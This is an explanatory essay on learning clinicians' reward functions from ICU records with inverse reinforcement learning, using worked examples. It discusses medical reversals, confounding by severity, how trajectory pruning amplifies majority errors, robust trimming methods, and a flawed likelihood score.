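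The remaining option is to have an expert panel review a sample of each doctor's decisions and estimate how much harm the mistakes do. The panel would probably catch the random slips, which are the errors that IRL already handles best. But a panel drawn from the same ward may well regard waiting for a second reading as sound practice, and would then set the bound too low for the doctors who harm patients by waiting.

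## How good clinicians' usual choices are

A ward's habits have to be checked against evidence from outside the ward. The most reliable check is a randomised trial, which assigns treatments by chance. Most trials test new treatments, but many have tested things doctors were already doing. The results of those trials are mixed enough to concern anyone who wants to learn good care from patient charts.

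### Established practices on trial

*A decade of reversal* (2013) reviews the original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a practice already in use. In 146 of them (40.2%), the practice was no better than a lesser therapy, which the reviewers called a reversal. Another 138 (38.0%) supported the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

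The review also covers 981 articles on new practices, and in 756 of them the new practice beat the standard of care. Doctors who had used the old treatment made no mistake given what was known at the time, but a program trained on their charts would still learn it. MIMIC-III, the database used in the intensive care studies described earlier, contains records of patients admitted between 2001 and 2012.

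Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched more widely and found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. Only 1,644 of those trials tested established practices, and the rest tested new ones. Among trials of established practices, the share is 24%. The researchers grouped positive and inconclusive results together, 1,229 in all, so their count doesn't show how many practices the trials confirmed. They checked each apparent reversal against systematic reviews, which pool the evidence on a question, and dropped 19 that the reviews refuted. For the remaining 396, the reviews agreed in 209 cases and were inconclusive in 109, and 78 practices had no review.

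*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a later count for cancer journals, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices from 2009 to 2018, or 13%.

These percentages don't measure the share of medicine that doesn't work, because researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, and editors choose which trials to print. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* reports that guidelines in that field seldom reverse a recommendation, but most of the recommendations rest on weak evidence such as expert opinion, and researchers may rarely test them rigorously. A low number of reversals can therefore mean either that a field's practices are good or that nobody has checked them.

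Of the 396 reversals, 45 were in intensive care. In one trial that Herrera-Perez and colleagues summarise, ten intensive care units required staff to wear gloves and gowns for every patient contact, and ten continued their usual practice. There was no clear difference in how many patients picked up resistant bacteria. Another trial, which they class under heart disease, tested the pulmonary artery catheter, a tube that doctors had passed through the heart since the 1970s to measure pressures near the lungs. This 2005 trial compared the catheter with clinical assessment alone in 413 heart failure patients. Adverse events occurred in 21.9% of patients with the catheter and 11.5% without it, and both groups spent about the same number of days alive and out of hospital.

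Whether a learned reward favors a useless practice depends on which variables the reward can include. Suppose the blood-pressure drug had no effect but doctors still gave it to 79% of patients. If the analyst has the right transition probabilities and the reward depends only on blood pressure, treating and waiting have equal value, so the program has no reason to prefer treatment. If the reward can also depend on the treatment, the best fit assigns treating a value of 0.4 in itself, and the program chooses treatment for everyone.

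### Doctors who treat similar patients differently

Trials examine one practice at a time. Comparing patients' charts is a cheaper way to spot choices that may be poor. When doctors treat the same kind of patient differently, either the options are about equally good or some of the doctors are choosing the worse one.

In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 15,653 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III for similar patients who were treated differently. They described each patient hour by hour with 123 variables, including past treatments, and asked clinicians to help refine the measure of similarity. They then grouped patients in similar condition whose mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg. Doctors could give these patients fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. In 19 groups, which the researchers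 call decision regions, doctors had chosen each of at least two options for more than ten patients.

One group of patients had only borderline low blood pressure, and their lactate, urine output and oxygen needs were not concerning. Doctors tended to give them a vasopressor anyway. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the best treatment under three definitions of success, and two of the three policies recommended not intervening. The researchers suspect that the doctors were reacting mostly to the blood pressure reading.

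That may well be a bad habit, but the same method also recommended no treatment for the two groups with the lowest pressure, under two of the three definitions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients probably did badly whatever treatment they got, so the program estimated little benefit from treating them. They don't claim that their policies are correct, and their estimates of the policies' performance come from old records, which are weak evidence, as a later section explains. Disagreement between doctors can help locate mistakes, but it doesn't establish who is making them.

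Disagreement could also reflect a difference in values, with some doctors more cautious than others. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) tested this explanation on radiologists who check chest X-rays for pneumonia at US veterans' hospitals. Chance largely determines which radiologist each patient gets, so the radiologists see comparable patients.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer. Suppose 10 patients in 100 have pneumonia, and a good radiologist diagnoses 12 and misses 1 case. An equally skilled but more cautious colleague might diagnose 25 and miss none, while a less skilled one might diagnose 25 and miss 3. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in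 diagnoses. Less skilled radiologists diagnose more readily because they consider a missed case worse than a false alarm and are less able to tell which patients have pneumonia.

An analyst who assumed that two radiologists were equally skilled would conclude that the less skilled one fears missed cases more, even though both may have the same preferences.

### Mistakes that show up in the records

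In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) looked for wrong decisions in emergency doctors' choices about whom to test for a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict from a patient's record how likely a test was to find a problem, and compared its predictions with the doctors' choices.

Test results exist only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. If the algorithm rates an untested patient as high-risk, the doctor may have seen something reassuring that nobody wrote down. So Mullainathan and Obermeyer could not assume that the test would have been positive.

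The researchers could judge unnecessary testing from the test results. Doctors tested many patients whose predicted risk was low, and those tests seldom found anything. Untested patients had no results, so the researchers looked at what happened to them afterwards. High-risk patients who went home untested often had serious heart trouble or died soon after, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their doctors had good reason not to test them.

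Some of those patients might have been too frail for a test to help, so the study also compares patients who arrived during different hospital shifts. Doctors test more on some shifts than on others, and patients don't pick their shift, so this comparison doesn't depend on knowing why any particular doctor skipped a test. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing were less likely to die.

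Doctors thus tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that the doctors ranked patients wrongly because they used too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. Fear of lawsuits or payment per test could explain the excess tests, but a doctor with those motives would still test the riskiest patients first. The ranking errors are systematic in the sense of the previous section. An IRL program that explained the same decisions by values alone might infer that doctors find it worthwhile to test people with chest pain, whatever their risk.

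Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a more recent study of diagnosis, published in *Science*. As Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, the doctor or AI system gets a short case summary, then asks questions and orders tests. A program answers from the full case file and invents a plausible result where the file has none. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that on 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's system named the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. It also reports that on more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, without the specialists they could normally consult.

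The study evaluates diagnosis and the cost of tests, but not treatment. Researchers can check a diagnosis against the finished case report, but they can't check a treatment the same way because nobody sees how the patient would have done on a different one. Misdiagnosis still affects treatment records. If a doctor gives the right treatment for the wrong disease, the choice will look like an odd preference to a program that has only the patient's measurements.

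### More treatment than patients need

Unnecessary care is common even by conservative counts. Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite work by Schwartz and colleagues, who found that at least a quarter of people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, received one or more of 26 low-value services during 2008–2009.

In intensive care, much of the debate concerns antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors must choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the organism, and broad-spectrum drugs work against resistant bacteria that ordinary drugs miss. In *Prevalence of Antibiotic-Resistant Pathogens in Culture-Proven Sepsis*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2020) studied 17,430 adults at 104 US hospitals whose cultures had confirmed an infection. Of these, 67.0% got broad-spectrum drugs. Laboratories found resistant gram-positive bacteria in 13.6%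 of patients and resistant gram-negative bacteria in 13.2%. At least 40% of all patients therefore got broad-spectrum drugs without having a resistant organism, even if no patient had both types.

*Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis* covers 241 US hospitals from 2017 to 2021 and includes patients in whom doctors only suspected sepsis. Among patients who got broad-spectrum antibiotics, 9.5% turned out to have a resistant organism.

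The other 90.5% shouldn't be counted as mistakes, because the doctors couldn't see the laboratory result. If they had no way of telling the patients apart, treating everyone broadly was right as long as missing a resistant infection does at least 9.5 times as much harm (90.5/9.5) as giving a broad drug needlessly. That ratio could be reasonable for a deadly infection, but broad treatment is harder to justify when resistance is rarer. *Precision antimicrobials* cites a study by Webb and colleagues of 1,995 patients with pneumonia caught outside hospital, of whom 39.7% got broad-spectrum drugs although only 3% of cases involved multidrug-resistant bacteria. At 3%, treating everyone broadly would make sense only if a miss were at least about 32 times as harmful as an unnecessary broad drug.

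The same review calls broad treatment essential in septic shock and whenever the diagnosis is very uncertain. Broad treatment is also easier to justify when the infection began in hospital. Resistant organisms often cause these infections, according to *Broader Empiric Therapy or Rapid Diagnostics for Hospital-onset Sepsis?* (Walker, Sorongon and colleagues, 2026). So treating broadly may be sound for some septic patients and wasteful for others. A model that puts them all in one state will learn a single preference for both groups.

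### Custom, guidance and outcome

The antibiotic figures also show how easily people confuse three standards of good care: what most doctors do, what official guidance calls for, and what improves patients' outcomes. In the US, the government's quality measure for severe sepsis requires broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours. A doctor may comply while thinking the patient doesn't need them, but an analyst who reads the chart as a record of the doctor's values would infer a strong fear of resistant bacteria.

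The table sets the three standards side by side for practices that Herrera-Perez, Zhang and Rhee and their colleagues discuss.

| Practice | What doctors did | What guidance said | Evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke | Used them widely | Use them | Trial: leg clots in 10% with stockings and 10.5% without, and more adverse events with them |
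| Fluids on the first day of intensive care for sepsis | Gave less than the guideline amount | Give more | Records: the larger amount went with higher mortality |
| Broad-spectrum antibiotics for sepsis | Gave them to about two-thirds of patients with confirmed infections | Give them within three hours | Records: both needlessly broad and inadequate treatment went with higher mortality |

Usual practice and guidance agreed on the stockings, but the trial contradicted both. Doctors who ignored the fluid guideline may have been right, so marking down every departure from guidance could penalize some of the better decisions. Guidelines can also go out of date. The gastroenterology review cites research in which specialist societies were more likely than journal editorials to keep recommending a practice after new evidence contradicted it.

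Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns from what clinicians usually do, but most people who want to use it in hospitals care about patient outcomes. A natural question is why they don't just grade the recorded decisions by those outcomes.

### Why outcomes alone cannot grade a decision

Luck is one reason that outcomes are an imperfect measure of whether a doctor decided well. In the original blood-pressure example, treating works 80% of the time and waiting works 40% of the time. Doctors treat 79 of 100 patients. About 16 of those stay ill even though treating was the right decision, and about 8 of the 21 untreated patients recover even though they should have been treated. Judging the decisions by outcome would therefore get about 24 of the 100 wrong.

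Luck averages out over many patients, but differences in severity do not. Suppose a ward has 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients, and a drug raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 20% to 40% in severe ones. Because the drug has side effects, doctors give it to only 30 of the mild patients but to 90 of the severe ones.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
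|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30 | 27 | 70 | 56 |
| Severe | 90 | 36 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 120 | 63 (52.5%) | 80 | 58 (72.5%) |

Treated patients do 20 percentage points worse than untreated patients, although the drug helps everybody. The drug looks harmful because sicker patients get more treatment and also have worse outcomes, which is called confounding by severity.

The problem also affects IRL, because the analyst usually estimates transition probabilities from the same charts. Suppose the analyst puts all 200 patients in one state and lets the reward depend only on recovery. Doctors treat 60% of them, which at a temperature of 0.3 means that treating is worth 0.12 more than waiting. But treating appears to lower the chance of recovery by 0.20. Dividing 0.12 by −0.20 gives a reward of −0.60 for recovery, so the analyst concludes that the doctors would rather their patients did not recover.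 The negative value in the previous section came from a bad custom, but this one arises even though the doctors did nothing wrong.

Separating mild from severe patients solves the problem in this example, but real charts record severity only in part, and doctors act on things that are never recorded. The antibiotic studies have this problem too. Rhee and colleagues adjusted for many measures of how ill patients were, but doctors may still have given the broadest drugs to those who looked worst. Yu and colleagues' ventilation study labelled cases as non-expert based on patients' outcomes, so it probably counted some very sick patients as badly treated.

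Records can also make a treatment look better than it is. Surgeons can perform a coronary bypass on a beating heart instead of stopping it and using a pump. In the 1990s, observational studies linked the beating-heart method to better early results, and it became popular again. Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe a later trial with 2,203 patients, in which those who had the beating-heart operation were 28% more likely to die within five years. Another trial, with 4,752 patients, found no real difference. Surgeons may have chosen healthier patients for the method, or early results may have been a poor guide to later ones.

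Trials avoid the problem because they assign treatment at random. The studies of radiologists and hospital shifts come close, because which doctor a patient sees is nearly random. But all these methods measure averages over groups, so a trial in which a drug fails on average doesn't prove that every doctor who prescribed it chose badly for their particular patient.

### Where consensus is a good guide

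Agreement among doctors is the strongest evidence when each of them would have noticed being wrong. A vasopressor raises blood pressure within minutes, and a doctor who gives too little sees the pressure stay low, so consensus about how to raise blood pressure is probably reliable. Consensus is less reliable on whether raising it helps patients with borderline readings survive, because no single doctor sees enough comparable patients to find out.

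Doctors' experience can reveal little about harm, as the heart catheter shows. A doctor who used it on 20 heart failure patients a year would have seen about four with adverse events, compared with about two if none had received it. Two extra cases a year would hardly stand out among patients that sick, so a whole profession can miss the difference for thirty years.

Clinicians get even worse feedback when the harm happens where they don't see it. An emergency doctor may never hear about a patient who went home untested and died the following week. Unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistance that shows up in other doctors' patients.

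The number of doctors who agree matters less than whether they reached their view independently. If a thousand doctors give early broad-spectrum antibiotics because a government measure requires it, their charts count as only one opinion. Where doctors split nearly evenly, as they did for some of Zhang and colleagues' patients, there is no consensus to learn from, and a 55% majority is weak evidence that its choice is better.

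Clinicians' usual choices are most trustworthy when a trial has confirmed the practice, as happened with 138 practices in the 2013 review. An unexplained departure from such a practice in a patient's chart deserves suspicion. Clinicians are probably also right when they agree on what to avoid, since a treatment that quickly kills patients would not stay in use for long. Most reversed practices failed less dramatically. By definition, a reversal means that doing less would have been as good or better, so reversals can show where doctors do too much but not where they do too little. Evidence of doing too little turned up only when Mullainathan and Obermeyer followed patients whom doctors had not tested.

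## Learning, scoring, pruning and learning again

Trials have settled only a small share of the decisions doctors make in intensive care, so an analyst who wants to remove the poor ones often has only the charts to go on. Bovenzi and colleagues learn a first reward from the charts alone and use it to decide which trajectories to prune. This can remove poor decisions from the data if they tend to occur in the same hospital stays and if the first reward is roughly right.

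### The procedure

The procedure has six steps:

1. Cluster the patients' measurements into states. Bovenzi and colleagues use k-means, which places a chosen number of centres at random, assigns every reading to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its readings, and repeats until the centres stop moving.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities and learn a reward for each state from all trajectories, using maximum-entropy IRL.
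3. Find the first-round policy, which takes the best action in each state according to that reward.
4. Score every trajectory. Bovenzi and colleagues considered a likelihood score but chose a deviation score, based on the average reward loss of the patient's treatments relative to the first-round policy.
5. Rank the trajectories and drop those with the worst scores.
6. Learn the reward again from the trajectories that remain.

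Several of these steps depend on choices that the data do not determine, such as the number of clusters, which Bovenzi and colleagues set at 200. With too few clusters, patients who need different treatments share a state, and a doctor who treats them differently looks inconsistent. With too many, each state has too few patients to estimate transition probabilities reliably. The researchers also removed extreme readings and any cluster with fewer than ten members, because the learned reward otherwise tended to be concentrated on implausible states.

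Bovenzi and colleagues replace a missing measurement with the patient's last known reading, or with a normal value if nobody has taken that measurement yet. A patient with no measurements therefore looks healthy, and treating that patient may look like a mistake.

The search for a reward also needs starting weights. Bovenzi and colleagues started every weight at 1 for patients with low blood pressure and drew the weights at random for patients with sepsis. Finally, the analyst has to decide how many trajectories to keep. Bovenzi and colleagues tried 20%, 50% and 80%, and mainly report results for 50%, but an analyst can't tell from the charts what share of stays contain poor care.

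### Why delete the whole stay

Bovenzi and colleagues delete a patient's whole trajectory, rather than only the decisions that score badly, because they expect a stay with a few recognisable errors to contain others that the first-round reward misses. They call this the key insight of the process.

Suppose a hospital has 800 careful stays and 200 careless ones. Each stay includes ten decisions that the first-round reward can judge correctly. Doctors get 2.5% of these decisions wrong in careful stays and 15% in careless ones. Two or more of these errors then occur in about 2.5% of careful stays (20) and 46% of careless stays (91). If the analyst deletes all of those stays, about four in five of the 111 deleted are careless.

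Now suppose that each stay includes another ten decisions that the first-round reward cannot judge, and that doctors get these wrong at the same rates. Stays average 0.5 of these hidden errors overall, 1.3 among the deleted stays and 0.4 among the rest. Deleting 11% of the stays therefore removes 28% of the hidden errors, even though the analyst cannot recognise any of them.

The table shows what happens if the analyst instead keeps a fixed share of stays, starting with those that have the fewest visible errors.

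| Stays kept | Careful stays deleted | Careless share of kept stays | Hidden errors per kept stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 800 | 82 | 10% | 0.38 |
| 500 | 330 | 6% | 0.32 |
| 200 | 612 | 6% | 0.32 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 200 deletions. About 660 stays have no visible errors, so deleting any of them only throws away data.

This depends on errors being concentrated in certain stays. If doctors get 5% of decisions wrong in every stay, the total number of errors is the same, and 86 stays still have two or more visible errors by chance. But those 86 have no more hidden errors on average than the rest, so the average remains 0.5 hidden errors per stay however many stays the analyst deletes. Pruning still removes some visible errors, but the analyst could remove those one by one and keep the other decisions.

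### Do errors cluster in real hospitals?

Safety records suggest that errors do cluster in the same patients, although the recorded errors are of a somewhat different kind. *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* (Garrouste-Orgeas, Philippart and colleagues, 2012) summarises IATROREF, a study of 1,369 intensive care patients that found 1,192 medical errors, 183 of which harmed the patient. Those 183 errors affected only 128 patients, compared with about 170 if they had occurred at random. Guidet, Moreno and colleagues (2006) surveyed 205 intensive care units over 24 hours and counted 584 safety events among 1,913 patients. These affected 391 patients, compared with about 500 if they had occurred at random. Because the survey covered a single day, differences in length of stay can't explain much of this clustering.

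Many errors also go unreported. Garrouste-Orgeas and colleagues report that in the IATROREF studies, voluntary reporting captured 2.2 errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 597 when a trained research assistant collected them.

These clusters are less clearly a sign of careless doctors. In IATROREF, the risk factors for errors were mechanical ventilation, insulin, central catheters and unscheduled surgery. Patients who need all of these are very ill, and their treatment gives staff many more chances to make mistakes. A deviation score averages over decisions, so it doesn't penalise a stay for having more of them, but the sickest patients also require harder decisions. If their stays score worst, pruning removes the patients for whom good treatment is hardest to learn, and the new reward mainly describes the care of easier cases.

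Several doctors usually treat the same patient over an intensive care stay, which weakens the premise further. If different doctors made the decisions on Monday night and Tuesday, we can infer little about Tuesday's decision from a poor one on Monday. The exception is when both doctors followed the same ward habits, but habits shared by the whole ward don't distinguish one stay from another.

### When the majority is wrong

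The analyst cleans the records using a reward learned from those same records. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces bias and warn that an inaccurate initial model may lead the analyst to remove relevant data. The damage is easy to calculate for the ward where doctors wrongly leave 70% of patients with low blood pressure untreated.

As before, the analyst infers from a treatment rate of 30% that normal pressure is worth −0.64, so the first-round policy is never to treat. Waiting loses no reward, and each correct treatment loses 0.26. Suppose each stay contains one decision and the analyst removes the 20 stays with the largest losses out of 100. In all 20, doctors rightly treated the patient. Only 10 of the remaining 80 patients received treatment, so the inferred value falls to −1.46. If the analyst keeps only half of the stays, no treated patients remain.

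The next table compares this ward with two others from earlier examples. In one, doctors treat 79% of patients and miss the rest through random slips. In the other, the waiting custom applies only to older patients, who make up half the ward, and doctors treat 55% of patients overall. In all three wards, the true value of normal pressure is 1 and the reward does not depend on age.

| Stays removed out of 100 | Doctors treat 79% | Doctors treat 55% | Doctors treat 30% |
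|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 | −0.64 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.32 | −0.94 |
| 20 | 3.28 | 0.57 | −1.46 |
| 30 | no finite value | 0.94 | no finite value |

Where the table gives no finite value, every remaining patient got the same treatment. The soft policy then fits better as the value becomes more extreme, so the estimate grows until it reaches the software's limit.

Pruning exaggerates the majority's preference in every ward, even where the majority is right. In the ward that treats 79%, the original estimate was already correct, and deleting untreated patients makes the doctors' preference for treatment look stronger than it is. A program that considered nothing else would still make the right choice, but if it also considered side effects, the inflated value could outweigh a real concern about them.

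Pruning works best in the ward that treats 55% of its patients. Most decisions about older patients there are wrong, but those about younger patients keep the inferred value positive, so the analyst deletes untreated patients of both ages. The estimate moves towards 1, but it would overshoot if the analyst kept pruning.

Adding age to the reward would undo this benefit. Older patients would then get their own value of −0.64. A 20% cut would remove all the untreated younger patients and then nearly two-thirds of the older patients whom doctors had rightly treated. Finer clusters can do similar harm for the same reason.

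Bovenzi and colleagues present their method as particularly useful when a large proportion of experts act suboptimally. That is true only if the experts make different mistakes, or if the first-round reward combines their mistakes with enough good decisions. If most of them make the same mistake about the same patients, pruning reinforces it.

### Trimming in statistics

Statisticians have long dealt with the same circularity when looking for faulty measurements. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives the example of five measurements of a length, one of which was recorded as 63.1 instead of 6.31. The error raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65. A common test flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, but the bad value shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation so much that it scores only 1.79. With the median and a measure of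 spread that is similarly resistant to outliers, it scores 1,277.5.

They call the first result masking, because the bad value distorts the standard and so goes undetected. The opposite error, in which good values look bad, is swamping. Both happen in the ward that treats 30%, where the first-round reward makes wrong decisions to wait look good and correct decisions to treat look bad.

Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, explain that the most harmful outliers are often hard to detect with a model fitted to all the data, because they shift the model until it fits them well. They recommend looking for enough good data points to fit a reliable model, which is easier than finding every bad one.

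Least trimmed squares does this for a straight line. The analyst chooses a number h, such as 75 out of 100 points, and looks for the line whose h smallest squared errors have the lowest total. The other 25 points can lie anywhere without affecting the fit. Unlike in Bovenzi and colleagues' procedure, the analyst chooses the line and the points together, so the choice of which points to drop doesn't depend on a line fitted to all the data.

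A method's breakdown value is the smallest share of bad data that can push its answer arbitrarily far off. It is practically zero for the mean, since one bad value is enough, and about 50% for the median. Least trimmed squares can withstand a share of bad points roughly equal to the share it leaves out, up to about 50%. Rousseeuw and Hubert call 50% the best possible value because most of the data must be clean.

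Pruning has a breakdown value below 50% even when it deletes half of the stays. In the blood-pressure example, the inferred value turns negative once the waiting custom governs 37% of decisions, because doctors then treat fewer than half of all patients. Beyond that point, the analyst deletes the wrong stays. On the ward that treats 30% of patients, the custom governs 62% of decisions, more than even the best trimming method could withstand.

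Outliers may also be correct. When Rousseeuw and Hubert fit an ordinary regression line to the temperature and brightness of 47 stars, four giant stars pull it so far that it slopes the wrong way. The measurements of the giants are accurate, but giants are a different kind of star. Rousseeuw and Hubert advise finding out why such points are unusual before deciding what to do with them. For Bovenzi and colleagues' procedure, that would mean having clinicians read some of the worst-scoring charts.

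### Earlier filters for demonstrations

Researchers who train robots from demonstrations had been filtering out bad examples for several years before anyone pruned intensive care records this way. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) explicitly assumes that more than half of the data come from experts. It also describes how a classifier that sorts demonstrations into expert and non-expert, then trains on its own labels, becomes more confident in its early mistakes. To reduce this problem, the paper combines self-labelling with co-training, in which two classifiers supply labels for each other. This reduces the effect of one classifier's accidental errors, but two classifiers trained on data from the same ward would probably both label its most common habit as expert, even if that habit is bad.

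Some later filters would be hard to apply in a hospital. *Good Better Best* (2023) introduces a method that identifies poor demonstrations without outside labels, but it works only for continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, not for a choice among four treatments. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) first trains a model to reproduce most of the data and then looks for points in sparse regions. It filters states and actions separately. That makes sense if the noise comes from control failures during robot recordings, but among patients the unusual states would mostly belong to people who are unusually ill, whatever treatment they received.

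### Random starts and smaller cuts

Bovenzi and colleagues propose two remedies for the bias of the initial model. One is to learn the initial reward several times from different random starting weights and remove only the trajectories that score badly every time. The other is to repeat the whole cycle, removing fewer trajectories in each round.

Random starts help most when a search can get stuck in different places. That is unlikely here. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes maximum-entropy IRL as a convex optimisation, so any local best fit is also the overall best fit. The problem is convex because, in Gleave and Toyer's derivation, the function to be minimised is the maximum of many functions that are linear in the reward weights, and such a maximum is always convex. With one weight per state, runs from different starts should therefore reach equally good fits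 if they run for long enough. Comparing them would expose runs that stopped too early, and trajectories whose scores depend on which of several equally good rewards the search found. It would not expose a majority error, because every run would learn from the same majority.

In robust statistics, each random start instead fits the model to a small random sample of the data, and some samples contain no bad points. The analyst then refits each model to the points it fits best and keeps the best one. If 20% of stays are careless, a random sample of five contains none of them about a third of the time. But five stays are too few to learn rewards for 200 states, and a random sample of fifty is free of careless stays only about once in 70,000 draws.

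Repeating the k-means clustering from different starting centres would be a more useful check than changing the starting weights, because the starting centres do affect the result. If a trajectory scores badly under many different clusterings, its low score is less likely to result from an arbitrary boundary between two states.

Smaller, repeated cuts can correct errors that a single cut cannot, but only if an early cut changes which treatment looks best. In the three wards above it never does, so three cuts of 10 stays give the same result as one cut of 30. Suppose instead that 100 doctors have one patient each. The 20 careless doctors leave their patients untreated, while 60% of the 80 careful doctors treat theirs. The overall treatment rate is 48%, and the inferred value is −0.06. If the careless doctors' patients also score badly on other decisions, a first cut of 20 removes them. The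 treatment rate among the remaining patients is 60%, so the value rises to 0.30 and waiting is scored as the mistake in the next round. A single large cut would score every stay using the original value, which wrongly treats waiting as the better choice.

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, tested repeated trimming on neural networks. Their method fits a model, selects the examples the model fits best, refits the model to those, and repeats. In one experiment, they mislabelled 40% of a set of handwritten digit images, giving all the mislabelled images of a digit the same wrong label. A network trained on all the images was 66.7% accurate. One round of trimming raised this to 74.3%, and five rounds raised it to 85.0%, compared with 92.4% for a network trained only on correctly labelled images.

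This is good evidence that repetition helps against systematic errors when most of the data are right. Shen and Sanghavi did not test systematic errors in more than 40% of the labels. With random errors, repeated trimming still helped when only 30% of the labels were correct, because the wrong labels were scattered over nine other digits and the correct label was still the most common. When doctors choose between treating and waiting, there is only one wrong option, so their mistakes can't be scattered in this way.

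The experiments also show that cutting too much lowers accuracy. When 90% of the labels in the systematically mislabelled set were correct but the researchers kept only 75% of the images, accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 92.4% without trimming. They could set the cut sensibly because they had added the errors themselves and knew how many there were.

Shen and Sanghavi's method chooses from the full set of images in every round, so an image that it wrongly drops can return later. If hospital analysts make each cut permanent, a good stay that they drop in the first round can't return. Letting stays return would fix some early mistakes, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement between two established ways of treating patients. Shen and Sanghavi prove that when data mix several groups, each following its own rule, repeated trimming moves the model towards one group's rule if the starting model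 is close enough to that rule and the group's share of the data is larger than the share kept. The theorem applies to simple linear models, and it holds even if that group's rule is wrong.

Correcting an error that most clinicians on a ward make requires information beyond their usual choices. *Skill Disentanglement for Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2023) begins with a small set of expert demonstrations and a large set of unknown quality. Hospitals rarely have stays that are certified as expert care, but an analyst could score each stay using only the decisions that trials have settled. If errors cluster by stay, patients whose doctors got those decisions wrong probably received poor care in other ways too. The standard would then no longer be what most clinicians do, although a stay with no such decisions would get no score.

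## Scoring by likelihood and scoring by deviation from the first policy

Pruning deletes the stays with the worst scores, so the scoring formula determines which care counts as poor. Bovenzi and colleagues considered a likelihood score, based on how probable a stay is under a model of behaviour, but chose the deviation score, based on average reward loss. They published no figures comparing the two.

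In principle, scoring by likelihood works badly where doctors have several equally good options, because each one is then chosen fairly rarely. Scoring by deviation avoids this problem but requires good estimates of what each treatment does. Each formula, as printed, also has a more basic flaw.

### The likelihood formula as printed

The likelihood of a stay, in the notation used so far, is

L = Π T(s′ | s, a)^I,

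where the product runs over all steps of the stay and T is the transition probability. The exponent I is 1 if the doctor gave the treatment that the first-round policy recommends and 0 otherwise. The analyst ranks the stays by the logarithm of L and keeps those above a cutoff.

Any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so a step at which the doctor departs from the policy contributes a factor of 1, the highest possible. A step that follows the policy contributes a transition probability, which is nearly always lower. If a doctor follows the policy three times and each transition has a probability of 0.6, the stay scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. If the doctor departs from the policy all three times, the stay scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The rule keeps high-scoring stays, so it keeps the second stay ahead of the first.

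Stays that mix compliance and departures have the same problem. With ten steps at 0.6, full compliance scores 0.006, and five departures raise the score to 0.078. A stay with only departures has the maximum score, so any cutoff that keeps at least one stay will keep it.

This criticism applies to the printed formula. The code may compute something else, and the published results use the deviation score anyway. But Bovenzi and colleagues say they rejected likelihood because it had trouble handling departures from optimal behaviour in changing medical situations. If their code matched the formula, we would expect that trouble, and it would be weak evidence against likelihood scores in general.

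The repair is to use the probabilities of the doctors' actions instead of the patient's moves:

ℓ = (1/n) Σ log π(a | s).

Here n is the number of decisions in the stay, and π(a | s) is the probability that the soft policy gives to the treatment the doctor chose. The policy has to be soft because one that always takes the best action gives every other action probability zero. A single departure would then make the score for the whole stay minus infinity, because the score uses the logarithm of that probability.

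In the blood-pressure example, where treating has a probability of 79% and waiting 21%, three correct treatments have a joint probability of 0.49 and three wrong decisions to wait have a joint probability of 0.009, so the correct decisions now score higher. Benac and colleagues use the same logarithms with the sign reversed to measure how badly a learned policy fits doctors' actions, but they do not delete any stays.

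### Unusual patients and long stays

The repaired formula leaves out the transition probabilities, even for steps that follow the policy. The probability of a whole trajectory includes them because it covers both what the doctor did and what happened to the patient, but they don't belong in a score for decisions.

Suppose two patients each get the recommended treatment three times. One follows a common course, with three transitions of probability 0.6 each, and the other an uncommon course, with three of probability 0.1 each. Their transition terms multiply to 0.216 and 0.001. A score that includes these terms would rank the second stay far lower because the illness took an unusual course, even though both doctors followed the policy. The terms also depend on the clustering. If the analyst splits one state into two equally likely ones, the probability of moving to each is half the original,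 so every stay that passes through either one looks less probable.

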